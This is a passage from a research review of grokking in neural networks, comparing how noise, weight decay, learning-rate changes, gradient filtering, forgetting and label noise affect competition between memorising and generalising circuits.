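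However, the same rule could suppress a general circuit that is still weak. Minibatch noise also fades once the network has memorised its data, because the noise comes from differences between the examples' gradients, which all shrink. With plain gradient descent, little noise would be left to break up the stored answers. Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, partly restores the noise by turning tiny, fluctuating gradients into steps of ordinary size.

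Chen and colleagues tested their theory on two image classifiers, not on tasks known for grokking. They counted independent neurons, those that were neither close to zero nor near-copies of another neuron. Higher learning rates generally left fewer of them. They also trained networks at a rate of 0.1 for different lengths of time before lowering it to 0.01. Training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by step 10,000, but networks that stayed at the high rate for longer had fewer independent neurons and reached higher accuracy after the rate dropped.

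The results for batch size fit the theory less well. In the theory, the strength of the noise depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size, so smaller batches should have much the same effect as a higher learning rate. But in the experiments, changing the batch size shifted the number of independent neurons in complicated ways.

### Noise and decay in the first grokking experiments

Power and colleagues compared noise and weight decay by training networks on the table for combining permutations of five objects. They tried nine versions of training, running each three times for every training set size, with 100,000 updates per run. All nine fitted the training data within 1,000 to 10,000 updates.

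The simplest version, full-batch Adam without weight decay, generalised to some extent, but only when the training set contained a large share of the table. Noise helped, whether from minibatches or from random numbers added to the weights or updates. Another version used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network's activity during training. Weight decay had the largest effect, and networks trained with it needed less than half as much data as most of the others. Power and colleagues report these results as curves of accuracy against training-set size and give no separate threshold for each method. They also found that the learning rate had to be within about a tenfold range.

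Weight decay cannot explain the noisy versions' advantage over the plainest one, because the noisy versions were trained without it. Extra passes through the data can't explain it either. Full-batch runs and runs with minibatches of 512 make the same number of updates, so with half the table for training, a full-batch run goes through the data 14 times as often.

Noise also doesn't work by shrinking the weights, as decay does. In one version, the researchers added a random number with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every weight at each step, which enlarges the weights. If nothing pulls a weight back, after 100,000 steps it will typically have moved by 0.001 × √100,000, or about 0.32. Across the network's roughly 400,000 weights, that would amount to a norm of about 200.

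Power and colleagues suggest that noise leads training to flatter minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. If stored answers are more fragile than the general rule, noise would select against them, which would support Pope. But they measured only accuracy, so they couldn't tell whether noise weakened the stored answers or helped the general circuit form.

Another version of weight decay pulled the weights towards their starting values instead of towards zero. This also worked well, though not quite as well as ordinary decay. Power and colleagues infer that a preference for small weights explains only part of the benefit of decay. The rest could come from eroding the stored answers, since a pull towards the starting values undoes whatever training has added. This pull would also stop the network's scores from growing without limit, which could prevent the rounding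 problem that Prieto and colleagues later identified.

### Full-batch training and batch size

Many later experiments produced grokking without minibatch noise. Nanda and colleagues, Manir and Rupa, and *Grokking Can Be Steered* all used full-batch updates. These networks had weight decay, so the results show only that a network with decay can generalise without noise. The simplest version of Power and colleagues' experiment used neither minibatch noise nor weight decay, and its network still generalised when it had enough data.

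Pope replied that in such cases, slightly wrong step sizes act as a weak source of noise. But once the starting weights are fixed, a full-batch run has no randomness apart from small rounding differences, so step-size errors would have to disrupt the stored answers systematically. Gradient flow has no step-size errors, yet Gning and Dohmatob's network still generalises late under it without weight decay. This counts against Pope's suspicion that perfectly tuned steps might prevent grokking, though the network is much simpler than a transformer.

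Recent work on batch size does little to settle how much noise matters. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) includes runs on modular multiplication with batches of 256, 512 and 1,024, at learning rates of 0.005 and 0.01. It notes that tuning the learning rate and batch size aggressively can suppress or delay grokking. But the researchers deliberately chose settings in which grokking persisted, and they were studying how the network updates its representations of the input symbols. A direct test would vary only the batch size, with the learning rate and decay fixed, and report the grokking delay in both updates and passes through the data.

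### Raising the learning rate after memorisation

A higher learning rate makes every step larger, including its random part. In the comments under the post, Tom Lieberum and Pope each tried Shah's idea of raising the rate partway through training.

| Trial | Change in learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lieberum, addition | 10 times higher from about step 300 | Generalised by step 450 instead of step 2,000 |
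| Lieberum, addition | 100 times higher | Accuracy collapsed |
| Pope | 10 times higher from step 1,000 | Never fully generalised |
| Pope | 50 times higher from step 1,000 | Generalised sooner |
| Lieberum, permutations | Increases during training | Never helped |
| Lieberum, division | 5 times higher from the start | Worked very well |
| Lieberum, division | 5 times higher once generalisation had begun | Destroyed the progress made so far |

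Lieberum's successful trial on addition provides little evidence about removing stored answers. At the normal learning rate, his network took about 500 steps to fit all its training sums, so he raised the rate before it had finished memorising them.

Pope's trials are more relevant. When he raised the learning rate, accuracy on the training examples fell to the level of accuracy on unseen ones, so the larger steps had erased most of the stored answers. At 50 times the normal rate, the two accuracies then rose together, but at 10 times they soon separated again as the network went back to memorising. The hypothesis would predict this if clearing stored answers helps only as long as they don't return.

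The larger steps may also have damaged everything the network had learned, after which it started again at a learning rate that happened to suit the task. The division trials favour this explanation. If the main benefit came from breaking up stored answers, raising the rate after memorisation should have worked at least as well as using the higher rate from the start, but it did much worse.

Raising the learning rate can also strengthen weight decay. With a decay of 1, raising the rate from the normal 0.001 to 0.05 means decay halves the weights in about 14 steps instead of 700. These were quick trials, and Lieberum called his first "quick-and-dirty". They show that a higher rate doesn't reliably speed up generalisation, but not what helped when it did.

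### Slingshots

Training can also disrupt itself. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on modular division using Adam without weight decay. The network fitted the training entries by about step 300 but did not begin to improve on unseen ones until after step 100,000. In between, training went through repeated cycles. In each one, the last layer's weights grew quickly while the network's internal features hardly changed. Then the training loss spiked, the network got some training entries wrong, the weights stopped growing, and the features changed rapidly. Thilak and colleagues call this cycle a slingshot. Accuracy on unseen entries often jumped around the time of the spike.

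Their explanation is that Adam's steps become too large for the shape of the loss. Adam divides each gradient by its recent size plus a small constant, ε. If a gradient has stayed near 10⁻⁶, the step is about 99 per cent of the learning rate when ε is 10⁻⁸, but only 9 per cent when ε is 10⁻⁵. On a simple bowl-shaped loss, a stripped-down version of Adam is certain to converge only if the curvature is below 2ε/η, where η is the learning rate. When η is 0.001, this limit is 0.00002 for the smaller ε and 0.02 for the larger. Thilak and colleagues suggest that the weights grow until the curvature is too high and a large step then moves them into a different region.

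Slingshots became rarer and generalisation came later as ε increased. At ε = 10⁻⁵ there were no slingshots, and the network had not generalised after 500,000 updates. Without explicit regularisation, grokking occurred almost only in runs with slingshots.

This looks like the disruption Pope had in mind, because a slingshot temporarily breaks the network's answers to its training examples. But raising ε both prevents slingshots and makes late steps much smaller, by a factor of 11 in the example above, so the network may have failed only because it was learning too slowly.

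Slingshots may help, but random noise does not cause them. Thilak and colleagues also saw them in full-batch training on 200 images, with AdamW and the related optimiser RMSProp, but not with plain gradient descent. Slingshots are also not necessary for generalisation. On the division task, adding weight decay led to comparable accuracy much sooner and without the instability. Rescaling the last layer's weights and inputs to a fixed size also gave comparable accuracy without the instability, but Thilak and colleagues do not claim that it was much faster. Gromov's networks also generalised late under plain gradient descent. Thilak and colleagues conclude that preventing uncontrolled growth of the weights may matter most.

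### Amplifying slow gradients

In *Grokfast*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024) found that making training less noisy can help networks generalise sooner. If noise were what made them generalise, this should have slowed them down. They treated each weight's gradient as a signal that changes from step to step, and proposed that its fast fluctuations lead to overfitting while its slow component leads to generalisation. At every step, their method averages the last 100 gradients, multiplies the average by 5 and adds the result to the current gradient. A steady gradient of 1 becomes 6, while one that alternates between 1 and −1 stays about the same size.

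They tested this on a transformer learning multiplication modulo 97:

| Gradients | Steps to 95% accuracy on unseen entries |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39,890 |
| Slow component amplified from the start | 2,940 |
| Slow component amplified after step 500 | 1,920 |
| Slow component alone after step 500 | Did not converge |

By step 500 the network had fitted its training data, so the amplification was most useful after memorisation. Adding a weight decay of 0.01 made generalisation about 50 times faster than in the ordinary run. The distance the weights travelled also varied much less between amplified runs, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that training had become more deterministic.

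Training on the slow component alone may have failed because the averaged gradient was out of date, which is a simpler explanation than a lack of noise. An average over the last 100 steps is about 50 steps old, so the network would have been correcting errors that had already changed. A real full-batch gradient has no such lag, and networks trained on full-batch gradients do generalise. Lee and colleagues instead compare the slow-component condition to training on larger, overlapping minibatches, and conclude that fast generalisation needs both components.

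*NeuralGrok* (2025) trains a second, small network to transform the main network's gradients so that an update on one part of the training data lowers the loss on another part. An update that only stores one answer should barely lower the loss on the other part, so the method favours changes that help with many examples. Pope expected ordinary training to favour such changes too, but *NeuralGrok* does not rely on noise to erode the rest.

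### Equal speeds in every direction

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, attribute the delay to gradient descent learning much faster in some directions than in others. In their simplest model, the label depends only on the first of two inputs. The first input varies a lot and the second very little, with a variance of, say, 0.001. The network starts with a misleading weight on the second input. Because the training points lie far from the boundary between the two labels, this weight soon stops causing training errors, but it still causes errors on test points close to the boundary.

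With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent reduces the misleading weight by only 0.01 per cent per step, so halving it takes about 6,900 steps. The useful weight gets halfway to its final value in seven steps or fewer. If both directions learn at the same speed, the misleading weight also halves in about seven steps. As the takeover claim suggests, the network must lose a misleading weight before it can generalise, but the ordinary gradient removes it without noise or decay. That weight also comes from the network's random start, not from memorisation.

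In real networks, Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob split each layer's gradient into its independent directions and rescaled them to equal size. On modular addition, modular multiplication and sparse parity, networks trained this way generalised after only a few passes through the data, while ordinary training went through a long plateau. All these runs included weight decay, so they don't show whether rescaling would be enough for fast generalisation without it.

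Grokfast reduces random fluctuations relative to the steady part of the gradient. Equalising the directions could do the reverse, because the weakest directions in a minibatch's gradient may be mostly noise, and the method enlarges them as much as any useful signal. If so, the two methods change the noise in opposite ways but both speed up generalisation, which is hard to explain if noise causes the speedup. A better explanation is that both strengthen slow learning that ordinary training leaves weak. But neither experiment measured the memorised answers separately, so the speedup could come from a general circuit growing faster, a memorising circuit fading faster, or both.

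## Experiments that speed up, slow down or remove one circuit

Changing one circuit and measuring both tests the question more directly than speeding up the whole network. This is difficult on the addition table, because the memorising and general circuits receive the same two numbers and give the same answers to the training sums. In-context learning, in which a network solves a task from examples in its input without changing its weights, offers a cleaner contrast.

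### Stored labels and copied labels

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, trained a small transformer on a task with two solutions. They drew K random items, each a list of 63 numbers, and gave each a random label of 1 or −1. Each input contains 100 of these items with their labels, then repeats one of those 100 without its label. The network can predict the missing label by memorizing it during training, or by finding the matching item in the input and copying its label.

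Copying is the general circuit here because it also works for items that never appeared in training, and remembering is the shallow one. New items test copying, while familiar items with no match in the input test memory. The addition table has no test of memory alone, since a general circuit also gets the training sums right.

With far fewer than 10,000 items, the network memorised the labels and never learned to copy, while with far more it learned to copy and memorised hardly anything. Near the threshold, some runs memorised and others copied, depending on their random starting weights.

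When Nguyen and Reddy trained the memorising part of the network separately, it could fit sets of up to 50,000 items. They concluded that the outcome depends on which circuit learns faster, rather than on the network running out of room to store labels.

### A race for the unexplained error

In their simplified model, the network's score for the right label is the sum of a contribution m from memory and a contribution g from copying. Both learn from the same error, as in Gning and Dohmatob's model. In schematic form,

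dm/dt = rE and dg/dt = sE, where E = 1/(1 + e^(m + g)).

E is the probability the network still assigns to the wrong label, and r and s are the two circuits' own learning rates. How fast each circuit learns therefore depends on the loss the other has not yet removed.

The rate s is tiny at first because copying needs two abilities that are useless apart. The attention head must pick out the matching item, with a strength β, and the output must take account of the label it finds there, with a strength w. Early in training, Nguyen and Reddy derive

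dw/dt = (c/N)(e^β − kw) and dβ/dt = (c/N)we^β.

N is the number of labelled items in the input, k is a number between 0 and 1, and c is the error that memory alone leaves, which starts at about ½ and falls towards zero as the network memorises. Each strength speeds up the growth of the other, so both stay small for a long time and then rise abruptly.

If we ignore the term kw, dividing one equation by the other gives β = β₀ + w²/2, where β₀ is the starting value of β. Copying grows rapidly once the total error c over training reaches N√(π/2)e^(−β₀), which is about 125 when N = 100 and β₀ = 0. If memory fits the data before the total reaches 125, copying never develops.

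The next table shows the effect for a case in which c falls exponentially from ½. (The exponential form is only an illustration.)

| Time for memory's error to fall by a factor of e | Time until copying develops |
|---|---|
| No memorisation | 250 |
| 1,000 | 290 |
| 500 | 350 |
| 300 | 540 |
| 260 | 860 |
| 250 or less | Never |

Copying therefore develops fairly soon or not at all, except in a narrow range. Nguyen and Reddy found this split in about 250 runs with K close to the threshold.

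They also predicted how the threshold depends on the length of the input. Copying takes longer in proportion to N, the number of items to search. The total error remaining before memorisation has fitted K items grows roughly as K^0.7, which they measured in networks that could only memorise. The threshold should therefore grow as N^1.43, so doubling N should multiply it by about 2.7. The measured exponent was 1.41. This is a demanding test because the prediction used only measurements of memorisation.

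Another prediction was about runs that fail to learn copying for a reason other than memory. In ordinary inputs, the missing label is slightly more likely to be 1 if most of the visible labels are 1, and this weak clue pushes w in the useful direction. When every input contained exactly 50 labels of each kind, the clue disappeared and many more runs failed to learn copying. A general circuit can therefore fail to form because it lacks an early clue.

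In the model, fast and complete memorisation prevents the general copying circuit from forming. If memorisation reduces the error by a factor of e every 200 time units, so that the error adds up to only 100 over time, copying never develops. The equations imply that erasing the stored labels once would restore the error signal and let copying take off about 60 time units later. With slower memorisation, copying develops without any erasure, which contradicts the claim that networks must always unlearn first.

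Weight decay does not always favour the general circuit. After the general copying circuit takes over, memorisation still improves, but very slowly because little error remains. If weight decay acts more strongly on the attention head that copies than on the layers that memorise, copying eventually fades and memorisation replaces it.

### Moving the switch point

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) tested the idea of a race by changing the speed of one circuit at a time. The data came from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain has ten states and a table of probabilities for moving between them. A two-layer transformer read a sequence from one of K training chains and predicted the next state. It could either identify the chain and recall its table, or estimate the probabilities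 from the sequence itself. Only the second method works for new chains.

An unmodified network went on to memorise the chains if there were fewer than about 94, and developed the general circuit first if there were more. Of 64 runs with exactly 94 chains, some had not generalised after 50,000 steps, and most of those that did generalise did so early.

| Change | Effect on the switch point |
|---|---|
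| Shrink the gradient for a part of the general circuit | About 2 times higher |
| Tell a later layer which chain produced the sequence | About 10 times higher |

For the first change, Gibson and colleagues shrank the gradient that trains the first layer to attend to the previous state, which slowed the general circuit without changing the network's calculations. The shift in the switch point is therefore good evidence that speed matters and that storage capacity does not set this point.

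The larger shift is harder to interpret. Supplying the chain's identity speeds up memorisation, but it also makes the memorised solution more accurate, because the network no longer has to infer the chain from a short sequence. Some of the tenfold change may come from this greater accuracy rather than from faster memorisation.

Both changes also favour memorisation. Pope's hypothesis concerns the opposite case, in which something weakens the shallow circuit. It would predict that slowing memorisation alone moves the switch point below 94, and the results make that plausible. They are mainly evidence about the speed claim, although near the switch point a difference in speed determines whether the general circuit forms at all.

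With between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, the general circuit formed first and eventually gave way to memorisation. This is the reverse of the order in grokking, and the general circuit forms without anything having to clear away memorised chains. The time before memorisation took over roughly quadrupled each time the distance to the upper limit halved. Gibson and colleagues infer that above this limit the network can no longer store the chains and so continues to generalise.

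They also blocked the usual general circuit by forcing the second attention layer to spread its attention evenly. The network still generalised when it had enough chains and an internal representation of about 100 dimensions. It used a circuit that averages information about pairs of states and decodes the average, the same kind that other networks use to recognise a stored chain. This weakly supports the reuse claim. It shows that one kind of circuit can both memorise and generalise, but not that a memorising circuit turned into a general one during training.

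### A crude rule that delays a better one

Gibson and colleagues' networks first predicted the next state from how often each state had occurred, and only later either memorised or generalised fully. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) had already asked whether this crude rule helps or hinders learning the better one. They generated each sequence from a new chain of two or three states, so there was nothing to memorise.

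Suppose a chain moves from A to B with probability 0.9 and from B to A with probability 0.3. In the long run, it spends three quarters of its time in B, so counting states predicts B with probability 0.75 every time. Counting pairs correctly predicts B with probability 0.9 after A and 0.7 after B. Edelman and colleagues' transformers quickly learned to count states, performed at about that level for a long time, and then switched abruptly to counting pairs.

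The researchers next trained networks on chains for which counting states is useless. In the example, this happens if the chain also moves from B to A with probability 0.9, because it then spends half its time in each state. These networks learned to count pairs much sooner and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original mixture of chains.

Networks learned to count pairs sooner when the simpler rule was of no use, which supports the speed claim but not the reuse claim. The experiment counts against the strict claim, because networks trained on the original chains also learned to count pairs without anyone first removing the simpler rule.

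But the new chains may also have made the better rule easier to learn. In Edelman and colleagues' analysis of a simplified model, the first gradient step on the original chains mostly strengthens attention to the current state. This helps with counting states, but counting pairs requires attention to the previous state. On the altered chains, the first step strengthens attention to the current state much less, so the network starts in a better direction as well as losing a competing rule. Edelman and colleagues say only that the simpler solution may delay the better one.

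### Strategies that compete and share parts

A shallow strategy can also help a general one to form. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on handwritten characters from 12,800 classes. Each input contained two labeled images, then a third image from the same class as one of them. The network had to label the third image.

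The network first learned a general strategy, which was to copy the label of the matching image. Later it relied on a partly memorised strategy. It recalled which label belonged to the third image's class, then copied that label from the input, regardless of which image stood next to it. To tell the strategies apart, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in test inputs. A network using the first strategy then gives the swapped label, while one using the second gives the label from training. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, as the balance shifted from the first to the second.

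The first layer's heads attended to the previous symbol in the input when the network copied from the matching image, and to the current symbol when it used the memorised strategy. The second layer hardly changed once it had formed. When the researchers put its final weights into earlier versions of the network from that point onward, the behaviour stayed almost the same.

New networks struggled to learn from scratch when the class labels changed from one input to the next, so that only the general strategy could work. But they learned quickly when given the second layer of a network that had finished training on the original data and so relied on memory.

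That second layer might have kept a trace of the earlier copying phase. To rule this out, the researchers took second layers from a network whose training data had allowed only the memorised strategy. Layers saved after 9.8 to 31.5 million sequences helped new networks learn to copy from the matching image. Layers saved earlier or later did not, presumably because the earlier ones were unfinished and the later ones had become too specialised.

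This is some of the clearest evidence for the reuse claim. Removing the whole memorising circuit would have destroyed a part that the general strategy could use. But the same study also found that the memorised strategy can obstruct the general one. The general strategy never appeared when Singh and colleagues moved a network with a fully formed memorised strategy to the original data, but it did appear for a time when they moved a less developed network.

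Their mathematical model combines both effects in one loss:

L = (E₁ + μ)E₂ + α‖a‖²‖d‖²

E₁ is the error of the general strategy, which needs the parts a, b and c, and E₂ is the error of the memorised one, which needs d, b and c, so progress on b and c helps both strategies. The last term penalises the network for having a and d at once, with a strength set by α. If μ is greater than zero, only the memorised strategy can reduce the first term to zero, so it eventually replaces the general one. In the simulation, d has 160 numbers to learn and a has 20, so the general strategy develops first.

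The model predicts that the faster strategy will persist if μ is zero. In the handwriting task, the matching image usually showed a different example of the same character, which made copying less reliable than memory. Singh and colleagues tested the prediction by using exactly the same image in both places. Copying then persisted in the small network and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one. This general strategy lasted because it had become as accurate as the memorised one, which the researchers had not removed.

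### Holding back an attention pattern

The same mixture of help and competition appears in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), which studies BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. Some of BERT's attention heads attend from a word to its grammatical neighbours, for example from an adjective to its noun. In ordinary training, this pattern appeared abruptly between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The model became better at distinguishing grammatical from ungrammatical sentences soon afterwards.

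Chen and colleagues controlled attention between grammatically connected words by adding a term to the loss. The term penalised this attention, and they reversed its sign to reward it.

| Treatment of the pattern | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppressed throughout | Complex grammatical abilities did not emerge |
| Encouraged throughout | Faster progress early on, but a worse model later |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | A better model at 100,000 steps |
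| Suppressed beyond about 6,000 steps, then released | A worse model, and the pattern remained blocked for a long time |

When the pattern was suppressed, a different strategy produced a sudden improvement at about step 6,000, earlier than the usual one. Chen and colleagues infer that the two strategies compete, and that briefly suppressing one gives the other time to develop. The resulting advantage was no longer significant after more training.

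The brief suppression fits the speed claim, since it made an improvement happen sooner that would have happened anyway. But calling the attention pattern a shallow circuit would be misleading because, although it is simple and appears early, the model needed it for grammar. The effect of permanently suppressing it therefore resembles the damage that the reuse claim predicts. A training method that removed every simple early pattern would have removed this one too.

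The effect of suppression also depends on its timing, which makes it hard to give a general recipe. Results were worst when the researchers lifted the suppression during the sudden improvement at about step 6,000. A disruption that helps at step 3,000 can do lasting harm a few thousand steps later. Chen and colleagues compare this to a critical period, after which a network can no longer easily learn what it missed.

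### Forced forgetting

Resetting weights is a more drastic way to remove a shallow circuit. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) used it to preserve a general strategy that ordinary training destroys, which is to infer a word's part of speech from its position. A reader does this with an unfamiliar word, such as the noun "gluck" in "the gluck is wug". For a common word such as "dog", a language model can instead store the part of speech in the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it.

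BERT models trained on books and Wikipedia got better at classifying made-up words early in training, but later did no better than chance. Anand and colleagues reproduced this rise and fall in a small model using an artificial language of 10,000 words. The model had to work out whether a word was a noun or an adjective and copy words in the corresponding order. One word in ten could be either.

One experiment used active forgetting, an existing method that repeatedly resets the embeddings during training, to prevent the model from relying on stored categories. The model kept its ability to handle new words but relied on position even for common ones. A second experiment therefore used temporary forgetting, which stops the resets after a chosen number of steps. With suitable settings, the model handled new words almost perfectly, used position for rare words and still used stored categories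 for common ones.

The result contradicts the strict claim, because the general strategy appeared early even in ordinary training, before anyone had removed the stored categories. It also weakens the takeover claim, because the stored categories did not have to disappear. After training with temporary forgetting, the model could classify new words correctly while still using stored categories for common words. The early resets had, however, protected the general strategy while it developed.

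This protection depended on the resets erasing the learned embeddings. Anand and colleagues note that ordinary regularisation can preserve in-context learning for familiar words but not for entirely new ones. Resetting the embeddings preserved it for new words.

Results from the artificial language also indirectly support the idea that circuits compete for unexplained error. With one word in ten ambiguous, stored categories could give the right answer at most 95 per cent of the time. When Anand and colleagues made every word unambiguous, stored categories could give the right answer every time, and the in-context strategy did not emerge.

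Zhou, Vani and colleagues (2022), in *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, propose a general version of this method called forget-and-relearn. A forgetting step removes unwanted information, and a relearning step strengthens features that remain useful under different conditions. They use the idea to explain the success of several existing training methods in image classification and language emergence, and to design more targeted forgetting steps. This comes close to Pope's account. The paper supports only the speed claim, because a benefit from forgetting doesn't show that learning would have failed without it.

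*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) reports that, in the settings studied, an intermediate amount of forgetting could make learning most efficient. We would expect this if forgetting removes useful information along with useless information, as forgetting Singh and colleagues' shared second layer would have done.

It can also be hard to tell whether a network has forgotten anything. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) distinguishes a loss of access, which affects all old facts together, from a slower erosion of each fact. A network may stop giving a stored answer even though its weights still contain the information. Resetting an embedding erases what it contained, but a fall in training accuracy, like the one Pope saw when he raised the learning rate, does not prove that the stored answers are gone. To check, an experimenter could retrain the network on a few of the old examples and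 see whether its accuracy on the others also returns.

### Supplying the general structure

Giving a network part of the general solution should shorten the delay if the general circuit is slow to build, but should not help much if the delay exists because stored answers must first disappear. In one such test, Eichin and colleagues transplanted finished middle layers, and the networks that received them generalised almost at once.

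A sparser transplant would keep only selected connections. *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (2023) tries to explain grokking through the inner structure of networks and links it to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small subnetwork that could have learned the task alone. An experimenter could take such a subnetwork from a model that has already generalised, reset its weights to their starting values and train it again.

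If the subnetwork generalised without a delay, its connections might suit the rule, or it might have too few weights to memorise quickly, as in Song and Ye's small networks. A fair comparison would therefore use an equally small subnetwork from the memorisation phase. Without this comparison, the experiment would still bear on the speed claim, but it could not show whether the subnetwork helped the general circuit or hindered the shallow one.

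In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) supplied structure without removing any connections. He trained one-layer transformers on 30 per cent of the addition table modulo 97, with a weight decay of 1. A second loss pulled together the network's internal representations of sums in the same group and pushed apart those of sums in different groups. Changing the groups changed the structure supplied, but not the form or strength of the loss.

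In *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, Howe (2026) tried further groupings on the same task. The table counts the runs from both papers that generalised within 50,000 epochs.

| Sums in the same group | Runs that generalised | Typical change in speed |
|---|---|---|
| No grouping | 10 of 10 | – |
| Same answer, a + b | 22 of 30 | 1.25 times faster at the highest strength, slower at lower ones |
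| Same difference, a − b | 14 of 15 | Slower |
| The same two numbers in either order | 15 of 15 | 2.7 times faster |
| Numbers of similar size | 1 of 15 | – |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 | – |

Grouping by difference uses the wrong rule for addition, yet it rarely prevented generalisation. Howe attributes this to both rules needing the same circular representation of the numbers and differing only in how they combine them. Grouping by size needs other features, such as whether a number is between 10 and 19, and it blocked generalisation almost as often as random groups did. How well the imposed structure fitted the general circuit therefore mattered more than how easy the structure was to learn.

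With grouping by the correct answer, eight of 30 runs failed to generalise in time, compared with none of the ten ordinary runs. The second loss also roughly doubled or tripled the weight norm, which slows generalisation. When Howe held the norm at 45, all ten runs generalised, typically 8.6 times faster than ordinary training.

In the later paper, ordinary training was just as fast at the same norm, so the supplied structure does not explain that speed. The structure made a difference at higher norms. Raising the norm by 10 slowed ordinary training by a factor of about 31, but slowed training with the correct groups by a factor of only 1.22. Howe presents this as a correction to the emphasis of the earlier paper.

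The timing experiments come closest to testing a structured starting point. When the second loss was applied only for the first 2,000 epochs, all ten runs generalised, typically 2.7 times faster than without it. All ten also generalised when it was applied only between epochs 2,000 and 4,000, with a speedup of 2.1 times. These networks normally memorise their training sums within a few hundred epochs, so the later application probably began after memorisation.

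This counts against the view that the network must clear away its stored answers before it can use general structure. It does not rule out the takeover claim, because Howe did not measure the strength of the stored answers separately, and pulling sums into new groups could have weakened them. The early benefit fits a different version of the speed claim from Pope's, in which building the general circuit sooner can shorten the delay whether or not the shallow circuit also shrinks.

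The random groups provide an ambiguous version of the opposite test. The network can satisfy them only by memorising, and none of the runs generalised, but grouping by size, which follows a simple rule, was nearly as harmful. Memorisation is therefore not the only possible cause. The random groups also delayed fitting the training sums to between about 10,000 and 15,000 epochs, so they may have disrupted learning in general instead of keeping an ordinary memorising circuit in place.

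## Experiments in which memorised answers must be kept

Label noise is a better test of the effects of continued memorisation than Howe's random groups, because a network can fit wrong labels only by memorising them. If a network fits every wrong label, such as 61 for 3 + 5, and still gets unseen sums right, it contains both stored answers and a working general circuit. That would refute any claim that a network must unlearn all its stored answers before a general circuit can form.

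The network might keep some stored answers and lose others, which limits this argument. If 35 per cent of the 4,704 training sums have wrong labels, the network has to store about 1,650 answers permanently. It could still drop its stored answers to the other 3,050 or so, because the general circuit also produces those. These correct stored answers are also more likely to obstruct the general circuit. In the models where two circuits learn from the same remaining error, the general circuit gets its useful signal from correctly labelled sums, and memorising those sums removes that signal. Memorising a wrong label instead removes an error that would have pushed the general circuit away from the rule.

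The wrong labels also become harder to store as the general circuit grows. Under a squared loss, the network is trained to output 1 for the labelled answer and 0 for the other 96. Without a general circuit, the network can fit the wrong label 61 for 3 + 5 by adding 1 to output 61. Once a general circuit puts 1 on output 8, the memorising circuit must also subtract 1 from output 8. A network that still fits its wrong labels at the end of training therefore has more than a weak remnant of memorisation.

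### Wrong labels on the addition table

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, trained a network on half of the addition table modulo 97 after replacing 35 per cent of the training labels with random ones. The network had a hidden layer of 500 neurons, a squared loss and full-batch updates. The outcome depended on the strength of weight decay:

| Weight decay | Accuracy on all training labels | Accuracy on unseen sums | Wrong labels fitted |
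|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near 100% | Near 100% | Nearly all |
| 5 | Between 70% and 90% | Near 100% | Some |
| 15 | About 65% | 100% | Almost none |
| 20 | Chance, after an earlier rise | Chance, after reaching 100% | None |

The learning rate was 0.01, so a weight decay of 5 shrinks every weight by 5 per cent per step, 50 times as much as in most of the experiments by Power and colleagues.

The network trained without weight decay is the important case because it had none of the mechanisms on Pope's original list for disrupting stored answers. It had no explicit regularisation and no minibatch noise, but it fitted the wrong labels and still added unseen numbers correctly.

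Networks trained with regularisation lost the wrong answers only after generalising. Accuracy on both the training labels and unseen sums first rose to a high level. Training accuracy then dropped suddenly to about 65 per cent, as the networks began to give the true answers to mislabelled sums. Weight decay therefore can't have made generalisation possible by removing the wrong answers first. It might have removed stored correct answers earlier, but that can't be determined from accuracy.

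The two circuits don't always coexist. With too few training sums or too many wrong labels, the network memorised everything and never did better than chance on unseen sums. Networks trained with the logarithmic loss also tolerated less label noise and needed much more regularisation than those trained with the squared loss.

### Pruning the two groups of neurons

Doshi and colleagues could tell memorising neurons from generalising ones because the general method uses waves. The inverse participation ratio measures how much one wave dominates the weights that connect a neuron to the 97 numbers. It is the sum of the squares of each wave's share of the total energy. A single wave gives 1, five equal waves give 0.2, and an even spread over all 97 gives about 0.01.

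In the network without decay, the neurons fell into two clusters, one with high ratios and one with low. Deleting neurons one at a time, starting with the least periodic, steadily lowered accuracy on the wrong labels, while accuracy on unseen sums and correctly labelled training sums stayed high. When the most periodic neurons were deleted first, accuracy on unseen sums fell and the network continued to fit the wrong labels. Largely separate neurons were therefore memorising the wrong labels and computing the sums.

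In the second kind of deletion, accuracy on correctly labelled training sums fell sooner than accuracy on mislabelled ones as the periodic neurons were deleted. This suggests that the network had stored the wrong answers more firmly than the right ones. The experiment therefore shows that the network did not have to remove all its stored answers, but it could still have removed some of those for correctly labelled sums.

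With a weight decay of 5, deleting the most periodic neurons made the network fit more of the wrong labels, because the general circuit had been masking stored answers. Nanda and colleagues saw the reverse before the jump in accuracy. For each mislabelled sum, the network's scores peaked at both the true answer and the wrong label, and the network output whichever scored higher.

### Different ways to suppress wrong answers

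Weight decay and dropout both left fewer memorising neurons and more periodic ones. Doshi and colleagues attribute dropout's effect to redundancy. The general method needs 49 frequencies, so a network of 500 neurons can have about ten for each. Switching off one of the ten does little damage, but a stored answer that relies on a particular combination of neurons may fail when one is missing.

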